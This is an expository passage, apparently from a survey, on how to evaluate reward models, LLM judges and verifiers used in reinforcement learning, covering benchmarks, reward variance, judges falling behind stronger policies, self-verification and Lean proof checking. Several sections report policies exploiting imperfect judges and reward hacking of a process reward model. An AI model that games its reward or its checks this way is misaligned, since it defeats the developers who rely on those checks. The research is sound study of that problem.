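RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts in six domains: factuality, precise instructions, mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and "ties". Most prompts have one right answer and three wrong ones, and a reward model gets a point if it scores the right answer highest, so guessing scores 25%. Prompts in the ties domain have several right answers, such as a request to name a colour of the rainbow. The reward model has to score every right answer above every wrong one, and it does better if the gap between right and wrong answers is wider than the gaps among the right ones. The size of the gaps doesn't affect scores in the other five domains. The final score is the plain average of the six domain scores.

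JudgeBench, by Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), consists of 350 pairs of answers to hard questions. GPT-4o answered each question several times, and the benchmark keeps one right and one wrong answer, so a judge cannot rely on differences in style between models. The judge sees each pair in both orders, and contradictory verdicts count as wrong. Tan and colleagues put chance at 50%, which is correct for a judge that guesses once per pair and keeps the same answer in both orders, but a judge that guessed separately each time would score only 25%. GPT-4o's score of 50.9% with a simple prompt therefore does not mean it was guessing.

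Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), by Frick and colleagues, has two parts. PPE Correctness uses right and wrong answers from five existing benchmarks. The human preference part uses votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. Guessing between two answers gives 50% accuracy on average.

In RLVR, a judge usually compares one answer with a reference solution. *VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tests judges on this task with 1,000 right answers and 1,000 wrong ones. A harder version has 1,000 answers on which five strong language models split three to two.

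| Benchmark | Chance level | High score | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 25% | 84.1% | Skywork-Reward-V2, 8 billion parameters |
| JudgeBench | 25% or 50% | 84.9% | GPT-5 |
| PPE Correctness | 50% | 87.0% | GPT-5 |
| VerifyBench | 50% | 95.9% | gpt-oss-120b |
| VerifyBench-Hard | 50% | 87.9% | gpt-oss-120b and CompassVerifier-32B |

These judges all date from 2025, so the best judges of late 2026 probably score higher, but the scores still show which tasks were hard. For example, on RewardBench 2 prompts with precise instructions, such as answering without the letter "u", the leading reward model chose correctly only 66.3% of the time.

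Accuracy also depends on the mix of answers in the test. If a share p of the answers is correct, then

accuracy = p × TPR + (1 − p) × (1 − FPR)

When half the answers are right and half are wrong, as in VerifyBench, accuracy equals (1 + J)/2, so 92% accuracy corresponds to a J of 0.84. In VerifyBench-Hard, 709 of the 1,000 answers are wrong, so a judge that rejected every answer would score 70.9%, only 1.7 points below GPT-4o's 72.6%.

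A judge's accuracy also depends on which model wrote the answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 64.3% on JudgeBench, but only 44.8% on a second set that Tan and colleagues built from its own answers. Each set contains only questions that the model writing the answers sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong, which makes the set especially hard for that model to judge. A judge's accuracy on other models' answers may therefore be a poor predictor of its accuracy on answers from the model it will be used to train.

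### Best-of-N and training favour different reward models

Malik and colleagues compared RewardBench 2 scores with best-of-N results for 113 reward models. Each chose among 16 answers from Tulu 3 8B SFT, a policy trained on example answers but not yet on rewards. The correlation between RewardBench 2 scores and average results across seven tests of mathematics, code, knowledge and instruction following was 0.87. This is strong evidence for 16 samples from a fairly weak policy. The correlation may not hold for thousands of samples, because Dorner and colleagues showed that only the very top of the score range matters there.

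They then used 17 reward models to train the same policy with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Nine were ordinary reward models built from Tulu models and trained on prompts like those used for the policy. Three were made deliberately bad by training them on preferences with flipped labels. The other five differed from the policy in their base model or training prompts. Before training, the policy averaged 54.1 on the nine tests in the last column.

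| Reward models | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 matched to the policy | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| 3 matched, flipped labels | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| 2 trained on other prompts | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| 3 built from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

The reward model with the highest benchmark score also gave the top best-of-16 result, 56.4, but training against it improved the policy by only 0.4 points.

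In these 17 runs, RewardBench 2 scores could be used to identify very bad reward models but not to rank the adequate ones. The published scores give a correlation of 0.72 between the benchmark and the trained policies' results over all the runs. Without the three bad reward models, the correlation is −0.72, because the mismatched reward models had high benchmark scores and produced weaker policies. Among the nine matched reward models it is about −0.3, which means little because their policies finished within 1.2 points of one another.

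A reward model and a policy can be mismatched even when they descend from the same base model and differ only in their later training, as Tulu 3 8B SFT and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct do. Malik and colleagues repeated the runs for the mismatched reward models with a weaker KL penalty, and the gap remained. Only three reward models support the finding about base models, and all 17 used the policy's tokenizer (its way of splitting text into tokens), so the experiment did not cover more distant families such as Qwen.

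Using a different benchmark would not have helped, because the mismatched reward models scored highly on RewardBench 2, its predecessor RewardBench, RM-Bench and both parts of PPE. Across the same 17 reward models, scores on these benchmarks correlated with one another at 0.89 to 0.98, although the three bad models inflate those figures.

### Why a perfect ranking can teach slowly

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, offer a theoretical reason why accuracy is not enough. Accuracy depends on the order of the scores, while most training algorithms also use the distances between them. Razin and colleagues measure those distances by the *reward variance*, the average squared difference between an answer's score and the policy's mean score on the same prompt:

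V = average of (r(y) − mean r)² over answers y that the policy writes

An answer that the policy almost never writes hardly affects V, however extreme its score.

Suppose a policy gives answers A, B and C equally often, where A is best and C is worst. Two reward models rank the answers correctly but space the scores differently.

| | Wide gaps | Narrow gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Scores of A, B, C | 1, 0, −1 | 0.01, 0, −0.01 |
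| Accuracy on pairs | 100% | 100% |
| Reward variance | 0.67 | 0.000067 |
| Chance of A after one update | 45% | 33.4% |
| Chance that best-of-5 returns A | 87% | 87% |

The update in the table is a single step of *policy gradient*, the simplest training method. The policy holds a number for each answer and converts these numbers into probabilities. Each step changes an answer's number by its probability times the difference between its score and the mean score. A's number rises by 0.33 with wide gaps between scores and by 0.0033 with narrow gaps. The policy trained on narrow gaps follows the same path but takes 100 times as long. Best-of-5 works equally well with either reward model because it returns A whenever A is among the samples.

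A KL penalty makes the difference permanent. With a penalty weight of 0.05, the policy trained with wide gaps would end up giving A almost every time, while the one trained with narrow gaps would settle at giving it 40% of the time.

The main theorem puts a lower limit on training time. For the policy's average reward to rise by a fixed amount, policy gradient needs a time of at least

constant × V^(−1/3)

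where V is the variance at the start, averaged over the training prompts. The constant depends on the size of the gain, the KL penalty, the maximum answer length and the network. The limit holds for the true reward as well as the reward model's own score. In the example, V differs by a factor of 10,000, so the limit is about 22 times as high for the narrow gaps, and the actual slowdown is worse.

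In a second theorem, Razin and colleagues prove that, for any starting policy, training can be arbitrarily slow with some perfectly accurate reward model and fast with some almost completely inaccurate one. The inaccurate model can misrank nearly every pair of answers as long as it scores one good answer far above the rest. The theorem proves that such reward models exist, but not that accurate ones usually make training slow. It also assumes a simplified policy with a separate adjustable number for every possible answer. For best-of-N, by contrast, they prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal.

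Multiplying the narrow scores by 100 easily fixes the example with three answers. GRPO similarly divides by the group's standard deviation, which would give A an advantage of +1.22 in both cases. But rescaling doesn't always help. If the narrow reward model also scores gibberish at −1, its scores look well spread on a test set that includes gibberish, and normalising them on that set leaves A, B and C almost equal. Dividing by a group's tiny standard deviation would separate them, but it would also magnify any small errors in their scores.

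### Reward variance in experiments

Razin and colleagues tested the theory on a policy with 2.8 billion parameters, using another reward model as the gold judge. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own answers and answers from an existing dataset. They made a sixth by compressing the gold judge's scores without changing their order. They also trained the policy directly on the gold scores. All the rewards were on the same scale. The table leaves out two of the mixtures.

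| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy, policy's answers | Accuracy, dataset answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on half of each | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained only on dataset answers | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Compressed gold scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold judge | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The compressed gold scores ranked answers perfectly but improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. For the first couple of passes through the prompts, training on one imperfect reward model even worked better than training on the uncompressed gold scores. After one pass, the gain in gold reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's answers and −0.51 with accuracy on the dataset answers. An average of variance and accuracy had the strongest correlation,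 at 0.94. These correlations come from a handful of reward models, and accuracy looks harmful partly because the compressed gold scores are among them.

Policies trained with the imperfect reward models lost their early lead. With longer training, their gold scores levelled off sooner and could fall, as in the over-optimisation experiments. Variance mainly affected how fast the policy improved, and accuracy affected how much it could improve before the reward model's errors stopped or reversed the gains.

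The best reward model also depends on the policy being trained, since a reward model that separates one policy's answers may give another policy's answers nearly equal scores. Razin and colleagues proved that such cases exist, then trained several policies against four public reward models and found that none was best for every policy. The reward model with the lowest RewardBench score, 65.4, had the highest variance in its scores for every policy's answers. Training against it raised its own score the most, but without a matching rise in the gold score, so high variance doesn't help without some accuracy.

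This might explain part of the mismatch that Malik and colleagues found. A reward model built from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct may separate a Tulu policy's answers poorly, or rank them less accurately than it ranks the benchmark's answers. Malik and colleagues did not measure either.

### What a better verifier buys in training

Replacing a poor verifier with a better one can make a large difference. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter policy on 374 short Python tasks. In two of their runs, a language model read each program and predicted which unit tests the program would pass, and those predictions set the reward. The table gives the average share of tests passed on 90 other tasks, minus a small penalty for badly formatted answers.

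| Source of the reward | Best result | Final result |
|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 0.487 | 0.487 |
| Verifier with 4 billion parameters | 0.704 | 0.652 |
| Verifier with 30 billion parameters | 0.871 | 0.869 |
| Running the tests | 0.900 | 0.884 |

At its best, the policy trained with the larger verifier achieved 93% of the gain from running the tests, compared with 53% for the smaller verifier's policy. The latter peaked after 39 steps and then declined while its reward kept rising, a sign of over-optimisation. Both verifiers accepted more than 90% of the correct outputs, so they differed most obviously in the share of accepted outputs that were wrong. But that share also depends on how many wrong programs each policy wrote. There was only one run per verifier, and Plesner and colleagues say they cannot isolate the cause of the gap.

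Yan and colleagues used judges of known accuracy to train a 3-billion-parameter policy on mathematics with GRPO. The two judges with the highest VerifyBench scores (92.0% and 94.8%) improved the policy. According to Gupta and Joshi, the two lower-scoring judges, Qwen3-1.7B (81.1%) and Llama-3.2-3B (61.0%), left it worse than before training. No judge scored between 81.1% and 92.0%, so the results do not show the accuracy at which a judge starts to help, and that point might differ for another policy.

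The harm at 81% accuracy is surprising. On VerifyBench's balanced test, that accuracy means a J of 0.62, and the experiments with randomly flipped verdicts suggest that a policy should still improve at that J. Either the judge was less accurate on the policy's own answers, or its errors had a pattern that training reinforced.

Replacing a verifier that is already adequate brings much smaller gains. Gupta and Joshi cite two cases in mathematics. The first is xVerify, a trained verifier whose 8-billion-parameter version scores 92.0% on VerifyBench, compared with 67.0% for the rule checker Math-Verify. Using xVerify instead of Math-Verify as the source of the reward produced a policy only 0.8 points better. The second is TinyV, a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier that rechecks only the answers a rule checker rejects. It improved policies by 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step take about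 6% longer.

VerifyBench covers more than the training task, which partly explains the xVerify result. Math-Verify scores 55.0% on the benchmark's multiple-choice questions and 51.6% on answers in words, but 85.6% on numbers, which are common answers in mathematics. The type of error also matters, because replacing a rule checker in mathematics mostly removes false rejections, which do less harm than false acceptances that a policy can exploit. Replacing a lenient judge with a strict one should therefore produce a larger gain than replacing rules with a better model, even if both changes add the same number of points on a benchmark.

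### A less accurate judge that trained better policies

Sometimes the less accurate judge produces the better policy. Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, had a language model write a checklist of yes-or-no questions for each of 130,000 user requests. To find useful questions, the model first looked at answers of varying quality and listed the ways in which they could fail. Scoring then worked as follows:

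1. The policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, wrote two answers to each request.
2. A 72-billion-parameter judge scored each answer 25 times on every checklist item, from 0 to 100, and the method averaged the scores.
3. Where a program could check an item exactly, such as whether a letter appears three times, its result was averaged with the judge's.
4. The method combined the items using weights for their importance, and kept the 40% of pairs that differed most on at least one item.
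5. The policy trained on these pairs with DPO.

On RewardBench, specialised reward models agreed with the labels more often than the checklist scores did. But the checklists produced policies that did better on most of the instruction-following tests.

| Source of the preferences | IFEval | InFoBench |
|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 77.3 | 78.1 |
| Skywork reward model, 27 billion parameters | 76.0 | 82.0 |
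| ArmoRM reward model, 8 billion | 76.0 | 83.5 |
| Same 72-billion judge, no checklist | 75.2 | 76.1 |
| Same judge with checklists | 78.6 | 84.1 |

The last two rows are the most informative comparison because they use the same judge and differ only in the checklist and its checking programs. Without checklists, training on the judge's preferences made the policy worse on both tests.

RewardBench may have measured the wrong skill. IFEval and InFoBench test whether an answer meets specific requirements, which is also what the checklists cover. On AlpacaEval, which tests general conversation, the policy trained with the Skywork reward model won by a wide margin. The selection of pairs may also matter. Training used only the 40% of pairs with the clearest differences, and a judge could be mediocre on average but still reliable on those pairs.

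### What to measure instead

A benchmark predicts training results better when it resembles the task. In *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark of 8,576 questions about ten cultures, each question with one good answer and three bad ones. They trained a Tulu policy with GRPO against 17 reward models and tested it on cultural questions in several languages. Scores on their benchmark explained more than 60% of the variation in the results, while those on a translated version of RewardBench explained less than 10%. GPT-4o helped write the benchmark and graded two of the three final tests, so its preferences may account for some of the agreement.

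The judge's error rates on the policy's own answers are a more direct measure. Gupta and Joshi recommend reporting the FPR and FNR, or J with its margin of error, at both the start and the end of training. Measuring at both points matters because the answers change as the policy learns. Gupta and Joshi cite a process reward model that lost accuracy during training when it was not updated. Measuring an FPR of 5% to within two percentage points takes about 450 wrong answers labelled by a gold judge.

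Verifiers with the same error rates can still affect training differently, depending on how their errors are distributed within a group of answers. Plesner and colleagues analyze two cases in which a verifier wrongly accepts 10% of wrong answers and wrongly rejects 10% of correct ones. In the first, it reverses every verdict in 10% of groups, so GRPO updates the policy in the right direction for 90% of groups and in the wrong direction for 10%. In the second, it makes one decision for all the correct answers in a group and a separate one for all the wrong answers. The update is in the right direction for 81% of groups and in the wrong direction for 1%. In the remaining 18%, every answer gets the same reward and the policy learns nothing. The average update is the same in both cases, but updates vary less from group to group in the second.

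Reward variance is easier to measure than accuracy because it needs no labels. A developer can have the reward model score several answers to each prompt and check how much the scores differ. This helps identify reward models that would train a model too slowly. But high variance can also mean that the reward model scores worse answers far above better ones, so accuracy has to be measured on the same answers too.

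None of these measurements shows whether the policy will discover an exploit. Liu and colleagues' two 4-billion-parameter judges agreed with the gold judge almost equally often, but training with them led to opposite results. Attacking the judge before training helps, but Gupta and Joshi describe a process reward model that withstood one kind of automated attack and was then hacked during training. A short training run scored by a gold judge is a more realistic test. A 100-step run might have revealed the problem with Plesner and colleagues' smaller verifier, whose policy peaked at step 39, but it would have missed the hacking that Huang and colleagues saw after about 450 steps.

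## Judging a model that is stronger than the judge

Training improves the policy, but the judge usually stays the same. A judge that catches most of the policy's mistakes at the start of training may miss many of the mistakes it makes by the end, because a stronger policy makes different mistakes. This can happen even if the policy never learns to exploit the judge. It can also happen when a developer switches to a newer policy and keeps the old judge.

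### The gap between producing and checking

A judge is most useful when it can check answers better than the policy can produce them. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measure this with the *generation-verification gap*:

gap = accuracy of the answers the verifier keeps − accuracy of all the answers

In an earlier example, the policy was right 30% of the time and 79% of the answers its verifier kept were right, a gap of 49 points. A policy that is already right 99% of the time can gain at most one point, however good the verifier is. Song and colleagues therefore also use a relative gap, which divides the gap by the share of the policy's answers that were wrong. In the example, this is 49/70, or about 0.7.

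In most of their experiments, a model checked its own answers. On mathematics, the relative gap grew with the model's training compute, at least for some ways of checking, while the smallest models gained almost nothing. When one model wrote the answers and another checked them, the gap was larger with a stronger checker and smaller with a stronger writer.

The gap also depends on the task. The table shows results for three Qwen-2 models on trivia questions and four-by-four sudoku puzzles.

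| | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion | 72 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia: accuracy | 13.9% | 29.1% | 41.5% |
| Trivia: gap, in points | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Sudoku: accuracy | 0.6% | 2.1% | 8.8% |
| Sudoku: gap, in points | 0.0 | −0.1 | 17.0 |

Checking a trivia answer takes the same knowledge as giving it, so a model that doesn't know the answer can't recognise it either. Other tasks are easy to check in theory but may still be hard for a particular model to check. Anyone can check a finished sudoku grid by looking for repeated digits, but only the largest model benefited on sudoku, where its accuracy roughly tripled. Song and colleagues suspect that the smaller models had seen plenty of mathematics being checked in their training data but little sudoku.

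They also trained models repeatedly on answers that the models had accepted as correct. On school mathematics, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds for models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. The chance of finding a correct answer among many samples also fell, possibly because the models had rejected correct answers that they rarely gave.

### Why a stronger model's mistakes are harder to catch

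In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models answer questions and judge one another's answers without an answer key. To compare how well the judges spotted mistakes, they used only problems that every model had got wrong at least once. In mathematics, the 72-billion-parameter judge Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers written by Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those written by Qwen3-32B. The pattern was similar in the other subjects, and for two judges that reasoned at length before deciding.

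Weaker models often contradict themselves, make arithmetic mistakes or never state a final answer. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini look for these faults in almost 99,000 wrong answers and found fewer of them as the models got stronger. A strong model is more likely to miss a case early on and then reason consistently from that mistake, so the judge sees few signs that the answer is wrong.

If the judge accepted every correct answer, the fall from 68% to 17% would cut its Youden's index from 0.68 to 0.17. Under the formula that El Mansouri and colleagues derived for GRPO, training a policy that is right 80% of the time would then keep 38% of the learning signal instead of 79%. This calculation assumes that the judge's errors are random. The real effect might be worse, because training could reinforce the pattern of reasoning consistently from a false starting point.

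On answers from strong models, GPT-4o helped little more than the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B, and each judge raised accuracy in mathematics by at most about 10 points. Filtering helped weak and medium models most. On a set of fairly easy problems, filtering with GPT-4o cut Gemma2-27B's lead over Gemma2-9B from 10.3 points to 2.5.

Judges fail differently on hard problems, where they reject more correct answers. Gupta and Joshi report that, in work by Zhou and colleagues, the share of correct answers rejected rose from 0.6% on the easiest quarter of problems to 49.0% on the hardest. A judge often solves the problem itself and compares the results, so its own mistake can lead it to reject a correct answer. Zhou and colleagues found such mistakes in 39.1% of the false rejections on hard problems.

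Gupta and Joshi also point out that nobody has measured this decline directly during reinforcement learning. Zhou and colleagues compared separate models, which differ in family and training data as well as strength. One training run might change a policy by less than the difference between Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-32B.

### Two ways to count false positives

Stronger models' wrong programs also pass unit tests more often, even though the tests don't depend on the model's reasoning. Iyengar found that the original HumanEval tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, an early open model, and 31% of those from GPT-4o. The rank correlation between accuracy and this false positive rate was 0.97 across 17 models, and 0.95 across ten models on MBPP.

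Iyengar presents this as a replication of work by Stroebl and colleagues, who found a strong correlation between accuracy and false positives on the same benchmarks. But they used a different measure, the share of *passing* programs that were wrong, which was higher for weaker models. This is the share that limits what a weak model can gain from repeated sampling.

Both results can be true. Suppose a weak model writes correct programs 10% of the time and a strong one 90%, the tests accept every correct program, and the false positive rates are those of Vicuna-7B and GPT-4o.

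| Out of 1,000 programs | Weak model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, all passing | 100 | 900 |
| Wrong | 900 | 100 |
| Wrong but passing | 14 | 31 |
| Share of passing programs that are wrong | 12% | 3% |

A user is still safer with the strong model, but the tests contribute less to that. Passing the tests multiplies the odds that a program is correct by about 67 for the weak model and by only about 3 for the strong one. Some of the rise in the false positive rate may come from the tasks, because the few tasks a strong model still fails may include many with poor tests.

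### When a new threshold is enough

Reward models return a score, so a developer can raise the threshold for accepting an answer when the policy improves. Iyengar used 19 reward models to score wrong answers to MATH-500 problems from Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. With the same threshold for both Llama models, 16 of the 19 reward models accepted more of the larger model's wrong answers than of the smaller model's. Iyengar then set a separate threshold for each Llama model so that 90% of its correct answers passed. With these thresholds, only 9 of the 19 accepted more of the larger model's wrong answers, about what chance would produce.

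The reward models had evidently scored all of the larger model's answers higher, right and wrong alike. A uniform shift like this doesn't affect best-of-N if all the candidates come from one policy, because best-of-N uses only their order. GRPO removes the shift when it subtracts the group's mean. The shift becomes a problem when a developer sets a score threshold for one policy and keeps it for another.

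Some of the decline Zhou and colleagues measured could have the same cause. Their judges accepted many more of the stronger models' wrong answers and slightly more of their correct ones, as they would if they had become more lenient. The judges gave only yes-or-no verdicts, so the results do not show how much of the decline a stricter threshold would have prevented. A fixed set of unit tests has no threshold to adjust, so catching more errors requires more or better tests.

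### Judges trained on older models' answers

A judge trained to compare answers learns from answers written by models that newer ones soon replace. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, tested how well such judges transfer. They divided nine models into a weaker group, which solved 17% to 26% of a set of hard mathematics problems, and a stronger, mostly newer group, which solved 42% to 50%. They then trained three base models in three ways on each group's answers, producing nine judges per group. Every comparison paired a right answer with a wrong one from the same model, and a judge had to pick the right answer in both orders.

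All nine judges trained on the weaker group's answers did worse on the stronger group's, by 0.9 to 6.2 points. Part of this drop may come from harder questions. Each pair needs one right and one wrong answer, so a strong model's pairs come mostly from problems hard enough that it sometimes fails.

Retraining gives a cleaner comparison because the old and new judges are scored on the same test. Judges trained on the stronger group's answers beat the old ones on that group by 0.3 to 7.6 points. On the weaker group's answers, they scored from 3.3 points lower to 2.1 points higher than the old judges, so a developer could usually replace the old judge without losing much.

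Developers can sometimes update an old judge instead of training a new one from scratch. Singh and colleagues continued training three of the old judges on the newer answers. This narrowed their gap to judges trained only on the newer answers from 7.0, 4.3 and 4.4 points to 3.3, 0.0 and 0.7 points, respectively.

Judges lost more accuracy on new questions than on answers from new models. In 17 of 18 comparisons, they were less accurate on questthat had not appeared in their training, by as much as 10.2 points, even though the answers came from the same group of models. A developer who updates only the answers in the training data may therefore miss the larger cause of lost accuracy.

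### Training a model to check its own work

If the policy and the judge are the same model, the judge can keep training on the policy's latest answers. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried this with three Qwen2.5 models in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*. Each model answered each mathematics question eight times, and a program marked the answers against a key. The model then judged a balanced selection of right and wrong answers and earned a reward for each correct verdict, but none for solving the problems.

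The table compares this with ordinary training on solving. The checking columns show accuracy at judging another model's solutions, and the solving columns show average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks.

| Parameters | Checking, before | Checking, trained to solve | Checking, trained to check | Solving, trained to solve | Solving, trained to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% | 20.2% | 21.7% |
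| 3 billion | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% | 28.5% | 29.5% |
| 7 billion | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% | 38.9% | 38.4% |

Training a model to check improved its solving about as much as training it to solve did, and the 7-billion-parameter model used about a quarter as many tokens per problem. Chen and colleagues conclude that learning to solve does not teach a model to check. That holds for the two smaller models, but the largest improved at checking by 4.4 points when trained to solve and 5.0 when trained to check. A larger experiment is needed to show whether the difference in checking gains disappears as models grow.

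The method still needs an answer key to label every verdict. It can produce a judge that works later on questions without a key, but it offers no way to train one on problems that nobody can mark.

### A verifier whose criticisms are checked

Mathematical proofs have no short final answer to compare with a key, and a strong model's proof may contain a gap that only an expert would notice. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo et al., 2025) trained a verifier to grade proofs. It lists the problems it finds in a proof, then scores the proof 1 if it is complete, 0.5 if it has minor errors and 0 if it has a fatal flaw. Mathematicians graded the first set of proofs, and the verifier received more reward the closer its score was to theirs.

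Under this reward, a verifier could give a flawed proof the right score while inventing the flaw it reported. The researchers therefore had mathematicians grade the verifier's criticisms too, and trained a second model, a *meta-verifier*, to judge whether the reported problems were real and justified the score. They multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's grade. The average quality of the criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the scores did not become less accurate. But the meta-verifier also measured that quality, so some of the rise could come from the verifier learning what the meta-verifier grades highly.

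The verifier then supplied the reward for a model that writes proofs. That model also had to assess its own proof, and its reward was

reward = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × self-assessment score

The self-assessment score is high when the model's own grade matches the verifier's and its stated reasons are sound. For a worthless proof, the model can earn a reward of 0.24 by assessing it accurately, but earns 0 if it grades the proof as perfect. For a proof worth 0.5, an accurate assessment can earn 0.62, while grading it as perfect earns at most 0.50. The model earns the most by finding and fixing as many errors as possible before answering.

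As the proofs improved, the verifier began to miss errors in a single reading. Shao and colleagues used extra compute to label these harder proofs and retrain it:

1. The verifier analyses each proof many times independently.
2. The meta-verifier checks every analysis that reports a problem, several times over, and a majority decides whether the problem is real.
3. If enough of the analyses with the lowest score hold up, the proof gets that score.
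4. If no reported problem holds up, the proof counts as correct. Unclear cases go to a person or out of the dataset.

This works because one of many readings may catch an error that most of them miss, and because confirming a reported error is easier than finding it. In the last two rounds of training, these labels completely replaced human grading, and in spot checks they agreed well with the experts. But judges that share a weakness can all miss the same error. Step 4 would then label a wrong proof as correct, and training on that label would teach the verifier to accept similar proofs.

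The finished model wrote, checked and revised its own proofs, starting from 64 attempts per problem with 64 analyses of each. It solved five of six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. Mathematicians graded these proofs, so the results do not depend on the model's own grading. The proofs of the fully solved problems had passed all 64 checks, and in its proofs of the other problems, the model usually identified the real faults. Because the system also relied on a strong base model and a great deal of search, the scores do not show how much of the performance came from retraining the verifier.

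### Proof checkers

A proof checker does not need to be as capable as the policy it judges. In Lean, the prover states a theorem in a formal language and supplies a proof in small steps, and a program confirms that each step follows from the rules. The program does not have to understand the idea behind the proof or be able to find the proof. It applies the same rules to every proof, including ones that no person could have written.

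The New York Times reported in *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science* that OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026. The hypothesis is the assumption that a logic problem called 3-SAT takes exponential time to solve. The refutation came with a machine-checked Lean proof, according to the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026). Checking that each step was valid therefore did not require an LLM judge as capable as the prover.

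Lean certifies only the formal statement, so people still have to check that it means what they think it means. If a formal definition of running time failed to count some kind of step, an algorithm could appear fast by doing all its work in those steps. Reading the statements is usually much less work than reading the proofs. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* describes a release in which a reader can check the translation by reading twelve formal statements instead of 249 pages.

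A formal proof may also establish less than the headline claim. In May 2026, an OpenAI model found a counterexample to a conjecture of Paul Erdős about distances between points. *human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled* recounts how the company Logical Intelligence translated the proof into Lean within a week. Lean certified only that a deep theorem of number theory implies the counterexample. The translation assumed the theorem, which readers had to accept on other grounds.

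Two attempts on P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve, show that a proof labeled "machine-verified" can still be wrong. *Lean 4 Machine-Verified Proof of P = NP* (Arthanari, 2026) claims that the two classes are equal, and Mintpath's *p-neq-np-lean* claims that they are not. They cannot both be right, and Quanta Magazine still described the question as open in December 2026. Mintpath's proof takes two statements as axioms, which Mintpath describes as classical results with published proofs. Lean accepts axioms without checking them, so if either one is false or mistranslated, the proof could pass Lean's check without establishing the result.

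Errors in formal statements also matter for training, because a policy earns its reward for proving the statement as written. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of five formal benchmarks that reported 4,833 findings. Some statements were trivially true, which inflated scores, and others were impossible to prove, which lowered them. A policy could learn to look for the trivially true statements.

Translation is also a weak point when a model does it. Gupta and Joshi describe a system that turns answers to ordinary mathematics questions into Lean statements and tries to prove them. About 15% of the answers it accepted were wrong, even though Lean had checked the proofs. The system was still accurate enough to be useful in training. One policy trained with the system checking its most common answer to each question averaged 35.40 on nine benchmarks, compared with 35.56 for training with the real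 answer key.
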